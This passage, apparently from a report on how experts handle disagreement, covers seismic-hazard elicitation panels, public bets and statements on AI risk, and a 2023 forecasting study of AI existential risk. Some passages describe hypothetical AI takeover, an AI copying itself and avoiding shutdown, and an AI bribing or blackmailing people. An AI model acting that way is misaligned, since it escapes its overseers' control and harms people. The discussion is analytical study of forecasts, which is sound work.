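- A technical facilitator/integrator runs the discussions and then combines the experts' judgments into one probability distribution.

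The same person can be a proponent at one time and an evaluator at another, provided that everyone knows which role that person is in. A team of two or three usually serves as the facilitator/integrator, because few people know all three of the subjects the job requires: the science, the hazard calculation and the techniques for questioning experts.

Most questions do not need all of this, so the committee defined four levels of study and illustrated the first three with a bridge in southeastern Illinois. At Level 1, a technical integrator, who works without a panel, reads the published research and estimates the range of expert opinion. At Level 2, the integrator also talks to the researchers. If one believed that large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years, the integrator would ask how they dated the earthquakes, how they know these were large, and what other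 people think of the evidence. At Level 3, the integrator brings that researcher and others together to debate the question, but still makes the final judgment. Level 4 adds a panel of evaluators, who each give their own probabilities, and a facilitator/integrator, who combines them. A single study can use Level 3 for its most contentious question and Level 1 for the rest.

For ground motion, the committee planned Level 4 around two workshops. Before the first, one person writes a paper on the available data. At the workshop, a large group discusses the data, hears about the strengths and weaknesses of each method, and chooses the magnitudes and distances for which to estimate ground motion. Proponents then run their models for those cases. The evaluators study the results and make their own estimates, using any combination of models they like. At the second workshop, they compare estimates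 and discuss the differences. They can revise their numbers overnight, and again more carefully after they get home. The facilitator/integrator spends about a month following up with individuals, drafts a combined distribution, and shows it to the experts before finishing it.

The committee advised facilitators to announce at the start that the group is not there to choose the best model or reach agreement. Like Tyre in double crux, facilitators should make sure people can explain an argument back to the person who made it, even if they reject it. They should also find out whether a disagreement is about a hypothesis, a set of data, the value of a number or the amount of uncertainty. If an expert's range is narrower than the spread of their colleagues' estimates, the facilitator should ask whether the expert really thinks the colleagues whose estimates fall outside that range have almost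 no chance of being right.

Experts also see what their answers imply. An expert who gives values for a and b, for example, gets back the time between earthquakes of each size. This feedback would have exposed the problem with Livermore's questionnaires. The analysts also run sensitivity tests, changing an input and recalculating the hazard to find which disagreements affect the result. If one expert's unusual estimate hardly changes the total, Budnitz and colleagues see no reason to argue about its weight. The hazard model lets analysts calculate how much a belief matters to the conclusion, which a pair using double crux can only imagine.

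### Describing the range of views

The procedure is meant to describe the range of views that informed specialists could defend and how much support each view deserves, so it can succeed without anyone changing their mind. Each evaluator first gives their own estimate. They then estimate what the whole community of specialists would say if everyone had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions. An expert can say that most colleagues would give a higher number and still defend their own.

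The committee expected this kind of agreement to be much easier to reach than agreement about earthquakes. It held two trial workshops on ground motion, and even after long discussions, the experts disagreed about which single model they would use. But when they divided their confidence among all the models, their weights were very similar. One participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." The panel would have looked far more divided than it was if each expert had named only a favorite model.

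The same aim provides a way to deal with an outlier. The fifth expert in the invented example is one of five on the panel, but might be the only one among a hundred specialists to hold that view. Budnitz and colleagues would then let the integrator reduce that expert's weight from a fifth to a hundredth, which would lower the mean from 1 in 4,800 to about 1 in 50,000. The fifth expert would still account for half of the mean.

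### The facilitator's power and the cost

The integrator has just made the estimated hazard ten times smaller by changing one weight. The integrator also has the main role in choosing the panel and can remove a member in consultation with the others. The committee defines an outlier as someone whose estimate is far from the others and whose reasons fail to convince the integrator and the rest of the panel. This adds to the integrator's power, because the people who disagree with an expert also decide whether that expert is an outlier. They may be right that the expert's view is rare, but it could still be true, and if most specialists share a mistake, even a perfect description of their opinions will include that mistake.

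Budnitz and colleagues also describe two experts whose probability curves differ because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other thinks it irrelevant. Whether the evidence applies is a crux for both, but they have discussed it and neither will change their mind. The integrator decides that the evidence is probably irrelevant at low values but cannot be dismissed at moderate ones, and draws a third curve that is not the average of the other two. The integrator has in effect settled the crux for them, whereas in double crux the two experts would have kept arguing or looked for an answer.

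The committee anticipated this objection and insisted that the integrator is not a "super-expert" with the final say on the science. It expected that equal weights would usually be appropriate after enough discussion. An expert who faces a lower weight must have every opportunity to defend their position to the panel and to independent reviewers. The integrator must also publish the original curves and the reasons for any changes, so that others can judge the decision. The committee preferred reviewers who follow a Level 4 study from the beginning because they can catch mistakes early, though it admitted that they may lose some of their objectivity.

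These safeguards make the integrator's choices more visible than they were in earlier studies. EPRI's analysts also chose weights, but had no panel to question their choices, and experts in some earlier studies complained that the way analysts combined their answers was a "black box". The procedure still does not ensure that two integrators with the same panel would produce the same curve.

Cost is the other main objection. The facilitator needs several months to prepare the first workshop, the modelers need several more before the second, and each expert on a Level 4 panel has to review all the relevant data. The committee acknowledged that for studies of a single site, the money is usually not available or the sponsor decides that the benefit is too small. The National Research Council's review of the committee's report opens with the sponsors' statement that the method's future depended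 on using it in a "meaningful and cost-effective way". The committee answered that a technical integrator can handle even the hardest questions for less money, with some loss of confidence in the result, but that approach relies even more on one person's judgment.

### Later guidance, and whether repeated studies agree

The procedure became part of American nuclear regulation. Federal rules require an investigation of each site that addresses the uncertainty in estimates of the shaking a plant must be able to withstand while shutting down safely. The NRC presents the committee's guidance as a response to that requirement. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) is a later review that draws on experience from studies at the two most demanding levels. The NRC has issued practical guidelines for both levels.

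The committee hoped that a study's results would stay stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared. The best test of the procedure would be to have two separate panels follow it for the same sites and see whether their means were closer than Livermore's and EPRI's had been. For the eastern plants, the NRC, EPRI and the Department of Energy instead worked together on a new seismic model, which Baindur (2012) describes as the product of a four-year project and a replacement for both of the 1980s models. Cooperation prevents a second conflict between rival studies, but it also leaves unknown whether a second panel would have given the same answer.

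The estimates have continued to change. The NRC had used a median annual probability of 1 in 100,000 as its reference value for shaking stronger than 29 eastern plants were designed to withstand. Preliminary results from the US Geological Survey in 2004 suggested that the figure had risen to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of new models of ground motion. According to PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants*, the 2012 model's developers compared it with earlier models at seven test sites and expected it to give a higher likelihood of a given level of shaking. These changes show that the convergence of Livermore and EPRI in 1993 did not guarantee that the estimates were right. They do not count against the committee's procedure, because new science can change even a well-made estimate.

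The most direct evidence for the procedure therefore comes from two trial workshops that the committee designed and ran itself. Unlike controlled experiments on structured group judgment, the workshops had no comparison group. They show that one panel can agree on how to describe its disagreements, but they do not show that a second panel would describe them the same way.

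## Public exchanges on AI risk between named opponents

Unlike the earthquake panels, people who argue in public about whether AI will destroy humanity usually have no analysts to question them and no model to test their answers. Three exchanges between 2021 and 2026 went further than most, because the people involved made a bet, wrote a joint statement or answered each other at length. For each, we ask who moderated, which cruxes the two sides named, whether any crux had a date and a number, and whether anyone changed their mind.

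### Yudkowsky's discussions with Ngo and Christiano

In autumn 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky held long written conversations with two less pessimistic researchers. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone. One of the researchers, Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, discussed with him how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Nate Soares moderated, but he was not a neutral facilitator because he ran the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded.

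Yudkowsky and Ngo's main crux was whether an AI system can be extremely capable without being dangerous. Yudkowsky argued that a system powerful enough to stop other people from building a catastrophic AI would have to be very good at finding plans that change the world, and that such a system would be hard to control. Ngo thought a system might make major scientific advances, including in AI safety, without pursuing large goals of its own. This disagreement matters a great deal to estimates of AI risk, but it concerns systems that did not exist in 2021, and the two did not agree on a bet or anything like one.

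Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether progress in AI will be gradual or abrupt. Christiano expects a slightly worse but already very valuable version to come before any world-changing AI. That version would attract many investors, and economic growth would speed up visibly before AI became powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky thinks the economy could look ordinary until AI systems become good enough at AI research to build their own successors, and that little time might be left after that. A gradual transition would give people more warning and more chances to correct mistakes.

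The two men then looked for something to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion on training one AI model. Christiano did not expect anyone to spend that much until after humanity had faced the main danger from AI, but he was willing to bet on growth. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he offered a 25% chance of real growth above 10% for four consecutive years before 2045, provided automation caused it. That threshold is lower than the roughly 19% a year needed for the economy to double in four years.

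Yudkowsky would have had trouble collecting on the bet, because unless the world was about to end, he would have to wait until 2045 to win. Christiano suggested paying him early if, for example, growth jumped to 50% in one year from below 10% the year before, but admitted that this was unsatisfying. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

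The two views explain much of this. People who expect an abrupt change and people who expect a gradual one can both expect fairly ordinary progress until the change begins. Their forecasts differ most once it is under way, which may be too late for it to be useful to learn which view is right.

### The Olympiad bet

The one near-term question Christiano and Yudkowsky found was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students, by 2025. They exchanged forecasts in November 2021, and Christiano wrote out the terms a few months later. An AI built before the contest had to be able to win gold within the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", and after emailing him Christiano treated this as exactly 16%.

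Even this question took some work to define precisely. Yudkowsky's estimate was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. They based the bet on an existing AI challenge, and he disliked its rule that the system had to be open source before the contest began. Christiano first gave less than 4% for the end of 2025, then raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. On the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said he hoped it would depend on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold, since that was what he had been predicting.

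Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those contests. He thought gold was more likely because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough, and an AI with four attempts might get a year whose problems happened to suit machines. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest gave the example of 2015, when a specialized program might have solved five of the six problems without being able to do anything like the sixth.

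In July 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. Willison quotes the announcement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, as human contestants do, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind also reported a gold-medal result. Both systems solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition, so these results did not contradict his 4% forecast.

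One reader of Christiano's post at first doubted that OpenAI's announcement met the terms of the bet. Another later reported that the market had resolved to "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed it, which meant Yudkowsky had won.

### How much the bet could show

Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano gave it. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" therefore favors Yudkowsky's model over Christiano's by two to one:

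0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

A "no" would have favored Christiano's model by much less:

0.92 ÷ 0.84 = 1.1

A reader who began with equal confidence in the two models should now give Yudkowsky's a 67% probability. Without the gold medal, the same reader would have moved only to 52% for Christiano's. A reader who began at 90% for Christiano's model should still be at 82% after the gold medal. Christiano expressed the stakes in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky would get one bit for winning, and Christiano would get an eighth of a bit.

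The bet looks weaker still from the position of someone deciding in advance whether to make it. Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, he should have expected to gain only about a twentieth of a bit, because he would probably lose a little:

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 = 0.05

If Yudkowsky had said two thirds and Christiano one third, the ratio for a "yes" would still have been two to one, but a "no" would have been just as informative. The expected gain would have been a third of a bit, almost seven times as much. A question on which two people disagree near 50% is usually a better test of their views than one where both consider a "yes" unlikely. Christiano would have preferred to be closer to 50%, with Yudkowsky holding the more unusual view.

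Most readers should also update by at most two to one, because the bet compared two quick forecasts. Christiano originally wrote that if Yudkowsky won, people should double the weight they give him. A reader objected that neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved his sentence to a footnote. He pointed out that people want to compare the two men's models, while the bet compared the conclusions they had reached after a few hours of thought.

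A further problem is that many people who shared neither man's views expected a gold medal. One reader of the post gave it 30%, and another said that most people working in deep learning would give a higher probability than Yudkowsky. The prediction market price was 58% when one trader began betting. Someone who expected fast but perfectly smooth progress, and therefore said 50%, would have beaten Yudkowsky by about three to one. The gold medal was thus evidence that AI was improving at mathematics faster than Christiano had expected, but only weak evidence about whether progress is abrupt.

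Before he lost, Christiano had similarly called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field in which he had never worked. He said the result would be weak evidence about his claim that progress is continuous where many people compete, because little money had gone into proving theorems by machine. He and Yudkowsky knew of other questions relevant to that claim but could not find one on which they disagreed.

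Christiano wrote down how an AI winning Olympiad gold would change his mind, which few people do in a public argument. It would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He gave a gold medal an 8% chance, so these forecasts imply that his 25% should have fallen only to about 24% if no AI had won. The Olympiad was therefore an important crux for his forecasts, but a poor way to choose between him and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky gave no matching figures in the discussion under the post.

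Another reader said that by the time the two men reached the bet, it was hard to remember which underlying models had produced the disagreement. A pair using double crux runs the same risk when they replace a broad claim with a narrower one they can check. The bet's question had a date, a number from each side and an undisputed answer, but it was only loosely connected to the original disagreement.

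### A joint statement from two rival camps

Two widely read AI forecasts appeared in April 2025. In "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described how AI systems might automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Later that year, in "A guide to understanding AI as normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two worldviews, or to understand one while committed to the other.

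That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had written neither forecast, joined them. Over two days they tried to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, but to everyone's surprise they found none.

Carlini then brought a larger group together and drafted a statement from his conversations with its members, who rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. His role was close to a facilitator's, and the process produced a written summary of both positions, which many arguments lack. The resulting statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), was published in November and contains eleven points of agreement.

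Their most useful agreement is about strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define roughly as AI systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning, adapting to new situations and working on their own. Both sides expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, they expect that people whose tasks AI takes over will mostly be able to switch to other tasks, and that when AI automates one part of research, another part will limit the overall pace. They also agree that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all.

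Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives by around 2035, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful. They don't give a probability for this crux. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of "AI 2027" think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade. Kokotajlo's median date is 2030, Larsen's is 2033 and Lifland's is 2035.

The agreement about the next few years depends partly on cautious wording. Everyone thinks it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems will outscore the best humans on most of the tests that AI companies now report. None of them would be "that surprised" if, at the end of 2029, AI systems still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Someone who gives such an event a 15% chance and someone who gives it 60% could both accept either statement. The group also thinks strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029,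 though the "AI 2027" authors only barely agree.

The remaining differences are mostly about what comes after that, and about how to interpret the evidence until then:

- Narayanan and Kapoor think that test scores reveal little about whether AI can replace people at work, and they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The "AI 2027" authors agree that there is a gap between scores and usefulness, but think it is smaller. They regard some tests of research and software skills as important evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research.
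- The "AI 2027" authors expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI can't come out of a laboratory alone, because developers would have to learn from using it in the real world, which takes time.
- Both sides want ways to control AI systems that do not depend on alignment, which means training the systems to act as people intend. The "AI 2027" authors expect such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so for strong AGI they consider alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but rely more on other controls.

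The speed-up from automated research is probably the best candidate for a double crux. Kapoor and Narayanan write that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself in this way. The short timelines in "AI 2027" depend heavily on the same process, so clear evidence that real-world bottlenecks had stopped it should lengthen them. But the two sides' predictions also diverge latest on this question, as happened when Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for predictions on which they disagreed.

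Narayanan may have given an earlier test in an interview. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he said he would change his evaluation significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would count heavily against his view, but its absence would barely count against the view of the "AI 2027" authors, who say they would not be much surprised by unreliable assistants even in 2029.

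The participants did not report that the meetings had changed anyone's long-term forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had moved their medians later since April (from 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively), but they attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. Without a record of everyone's probabilities before and after the workshop, we cannot tell whether it changed them.

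However, the statement may be more useful to a policymaker than a shared crux would have been. Six of its eleven points are about alignment and policy. Both sides want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that it would be dangerous for a company to make rapid gains in AI capability in secret. A government can act on these points without deciding whether strong AGI will arrive by 2035. The group also said it was still working on measurements that would show early which of the two futures was more likely, the question the workshop could not answer.

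### Alexander and Pinker without a facilitator

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, also co-wrote "AI 2027". On September 20, 2026, he challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI risk. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He argued that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He also thought that bets should be about verifiable predictions, while Alexander had wanted an audience to vote.

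In his reply, Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said that finding the truth had not been his purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable and wanted to confront him with it. He had accused Pinker of spreading personal attacks, such as the claim that people fear AI because they are male. Pinker denied calling him names and said that criticizing an idea is different from attacking the person who holds it. He stood by his view that most AI doom scenarios are preposterous.

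Much of this exchange was a dispute about conduct, and no third party was there to separate it from the dispute about AI. Alexander tried to do so himself: he planned to answer Pinker's arguments first and attack his honor afterwards.

Pinker's letter contained four arguments. In the first, as Alexander quotes it, Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting.

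Alexander replied that he needs only the ordinary observation that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models is more intelligent than the last, and that if this continues, one of them will eventually surpass humans. He cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests of very different skills. He conceded that an AI system may be much better at some tasks than at others, but argued that if it keeps improving, it should eventually surpass people even at its weakest tasks. He compared Pinker's argument to a parody in which philosophers deny that any machine could be larger than a human because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

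This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning, but that claim may not be a crux for Pinker. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of his letter, reports another of his objections, that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He could accept everything Alexander wrote about GPT models and still think extinction very unlikely, because a superhuman system might have no wish to take over. The argument about intelligence matters more to Alexander, who would have much less reason to worry if AI stopped improving before it reached human level. A facilitator would have asked Pinker early on whether losing that argument would change his answer about extinction.

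Pinker's point about experiments might have been more productive, because Alexander partly agrees with it. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander notes that new technology normally requires many people to tinker with existing technology, which could slow down even a very intelligent machine. He gives a 50% chance that, within ten years of human-level AI, an AI with its own laboratories and factories could produce a century of technological progress in one year. Pinker could have given his own probability, and the two could then have discussed how much the need for experiments would slow such an AI down.

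Pinker and Alexander also agree on more than the tone of their letters suggests. Both think AI is dangerous enough to need outside supervision, though they disagree about extinction. According to IT之家, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He takes the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development.

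Pinker's admission about language models is the clearest change of mind in the exchange, but it came in his first letter, so Alexander's reply did not cause it. Their argument about capability goes back at least to 2022, when both took part in an email discussion that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Aaronson recalled that GPT-3's abilities had impressed him and Alexander more than its blunders, and that Pinker had reacted the other way. In his letter, Alexander accuses Pinker of repeatedly doubting that AI would improve, and cites as one example a 2023 remark in which Pinker doubted it would improve "exponentially". Pinker gave no measure of improvement or date, so the two can still disagree about whether he was wrong.

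In November, Pinker (2026) published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in which he remained skeptical on the larger question. He noted that Alexander had put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three without giving a date. A few days later, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced a podcast with Pinker by asking where such precise-sounding estimates come from.

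Pinker is right that those estimates don't include a date for extinction, but Alexander has dated some of the steps that would come before it. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He also gives a 50% chance that, within ten years of AI reaching that level, humans would no longer plausibly be able to stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them.

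The first of these forecasts, for 2027, could have become the kind of bet Pinker said he preferred. If a skeptic gave it a 5% chance, a "yes" would favor Alexander's model by five to one, and a "no" would favor the skeptic's by about 1.3 to one. Either result would be more informative than the same result in the Olympiad bet. The two sides would first have to agree on how to tell whether an AI is intelligent enough to do a job that no employer has yet given it.

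## The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study: how the sessions were run

The Forecasting Research Institute asks participants for probabilities before, during and after a debate, whereas people who argue about AI risk in public seldom record what they believed beforehand. It ran its 2023 study because a much larger project the year before had brought experts and superforecasters together for months, and they still disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

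### The 2022 tournament

That project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. About 170 people took part, half of them superforecasters and half experts from universities, research labs and think tanks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they debated 59 questions about long-run risks and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Everyone first made forecasts alone. The organizers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the merged groups debated the questions again before each member made new forecasts.

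The organizers wanted good arguments as well as good forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they designed the process to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They could score short-range questions within a few years, but they could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about extinction.

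Two of the organizers, Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had already worked on this problem. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested a method in which forecasters predict what other forecasters will say. If the others are trying to be accurate, a careful estimate of the event is also a good guess at their estimates. In one experiment, people who used this method were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. Shortly before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended the method for questions about existential risk. It gives superforecasters a reason to find out what experts believe but not to agree with them, and it can't expose a mistake that everyone shares.

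At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Their estimates for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were 12% and 2.13%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the 2023 study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk in the tournament, including nuclear war, but that the difference was much larger for AI.

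The organizers had expected debate to bring the estimates together. Avital Morris, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, reports that on the questions where people disagreed most, they disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the start. By then, the organizers had collected more than five million words of reasoning and discussion.

The groups' short-range forecasts did not explain the gap. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, a small difference compared with the eightfold gap in their estimates of extinction risk. Both dates were too late. On many other short-range questions the groups agreed. Morris points out that if two people expect the same things to happen by 2030, seeing what happens will not show which of them is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy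 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall on 38 questions.

### Too little contact, or the wrong experts

Some critics thought the two groups had not engaged with each other enough. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Damien Laird, who noticed that people posted fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for AI risk, and that a couple of months was not enough time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions.

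Peter McCluskey, a participant, thought the tournament had the wrong experts. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and believed the organizers had chosen people because they had a respectable publication on AI, nuclear, climate or biological risks. He granted that each knew more about one of those fields than pundits or politicians do, but thought their forecasts might be only a little more accurate than random guesses. He also admitted that he was unprepared to argue with smart people who thought AI was overhyped, because he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten such people existed. If other participants who worried about AI were equally unprepared, the superforecasters may have rejected a weak version of the case for worrying.

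More discussion would address Laird's and Alexander's complaint, and different participants would address McCluskey's. The institute made both changes at once, so if the two sides had then converged, it would have been hard to say which change was responsible. If they still disagreed, that would count against both explanations for the disagreement.

### Who took part in 2023

The new study ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, and had 22 participants. Its ultimate question, U, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the world economy falls below $1 trillion a year or the population falls below one million before 2100, and stays there for at least a million years. This is slightly broader than extinction, the outcome in the tournament's best-known question.

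| | Skeptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who know about AI |
| Estimate required | Below 1% for extinction from AI, as given in the tournament | Above 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, as the institute expected them to say |
| How the institute found them | Its own staff or other tournament participants noticed their good reasoning and cooperative manner | Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended people, and a wider search followed |
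| Median estimate of U at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |

The wider search for concerned participants included research organizations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Rosenberg and colleagues report that several of the people they chose had strong public track records in short-range forecasting, so the concerned group, like the skeptics, included skilled forecasters.

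The institute asked everyone to work three to ten hours a week for eight weeks, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid them by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked the paid maximum of ten hours a week, while the median concerned participant worked just under four. Skeptics had extra reading and meetings, and they also generally chose to spend more time on their forecasts and explanations.

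### Reading, calls and the forum

Before the discussions, the institute asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Karnofsky's essays discuss how AI could transform the world within decades. Most of the skeptics also attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. These steps answered Alexander's complaint, but they presented only the concerned group's case. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching reading list for the concerned group.

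Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one member of the other group. Each person summarized the other's view, and then both tried to think of cruxes. A member of the institute's staff moderated about 35 of the calls, each an hour long, steering the discussion and asking follow-up questions. A few pairs talked without a moderator. The institute recorded the calls so its researchers could later check what people had said.

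Both parts of a call resemble double crux as Eli Tyre teaches it, but a pair did not have to find a shared crux. They could propose something that would change only one person's mind, and the institute would consider it alongside everyone else's ideas. The calls were also much shorter than Tyre's sessions. In two months of fortnightly calls, a participant would have spent about four hours talking with at most four of the eleven opponents. About two thirds of the 121 possible pairs across the two groups therefore never had a call.

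Most of the discussion therefore happened in writing, on a website with a forum and a place to enter forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts there and commented on one another's explanations. Moderators looked for important disagreements and started threads about them. They also tried to keep the discussion cooperative, and intervened a few times when people became combative.

At the end, the institute asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. It found that each group's summary of its opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written, and concluded that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. This is good evidence that people had listened, though the match was not complete. A reader of the institute's online summary pointed out that the skeptics' account left out the concerned group's first argument, that human survival would require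 many things to go right. The omission may matter a lot, because someone who multiplies the chances of every step toward extinction will get a low risk of extinction, while someone who multiplies the chances of every step toward survival may get a high one.

Morris describes a stricter check that the institute wanted to use in such work. In an ideological Turing test, a skeptic would write the case for concern, and judges would try to tell it apart from one written by someone who believed it. She also wanted people to show that they understood an argument before they could rebut it. The 2023 calls came close to this by beginning with summaries, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask participants during the project whether the other side understood them. Some participants said in their final comments that it did not. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and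 one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied.

Karger also defended the study against the criticism that participants had not engaged enough. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he said participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on these topics, and he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. His estimate fits the skeptics better than the concerned group, whose median was 31 hours. But critics had said it was the skeptics who hadn't heard the arguments, and the skeptics had plenty of time to consider them during the study.

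### From 250 ideas to four questions

The institute looked for short-range cruxes, usually questions about whether an event would happen by 2030. It told participants that it would measure a crux's strength by its value of information (VOI), which is how much one person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about U. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas in calls and on the forum. Staff also considered ideas that AI experts had suggested for another institute project.

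Every two weeks, the staff picked about eleven promising ideas and quickly turned them into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each "flash" forecast and answered 33 questions over three rounds. The staff then wrote more rigorous versions of the most promising questions and asked participants to spend about an hour on each and write an explanation. These four questions concerned AI regulation, whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, whether AI would kill people in two increasingly deadly events, and whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. The growth question ran until 2070, and participants had begun working on questions about such growth at the start of the study.

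The argument about robots went through the earlier stages of this process. A skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Ash doubted most extinction scenarios that did not involve great advances in robotics, because machines are hard to keep running. Quentin, from the concerned group, thought an AI could do without robots by working through computer systems, or by bribing or blackmailing people. The moderators opened a thread on robotics to look for cruxes. One of the 33 questions then asked whether, by January 1, 2030, an AI with suitable robotic equipment could follow written instructions to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. The staff took this wording from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

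The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and the median skeptic gave it 5%. The concerned group's median estimate of U would be 25% if a robot did build the car and 20% if none did. The skeptics' median would be 0.20% if one did and 0.12% if none did. The question did not get an hour-long forecast.

The question was precise but may not have captured the original disagreement. A single successful demonstration would be enough for a "yes", but Ash was worried about keeping machines running. The question also could not settle whether an AI needs robots at all, which was Quentin's point. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty when they replaced their argument about AI progress with a bet on the Mathematical Olympiad.

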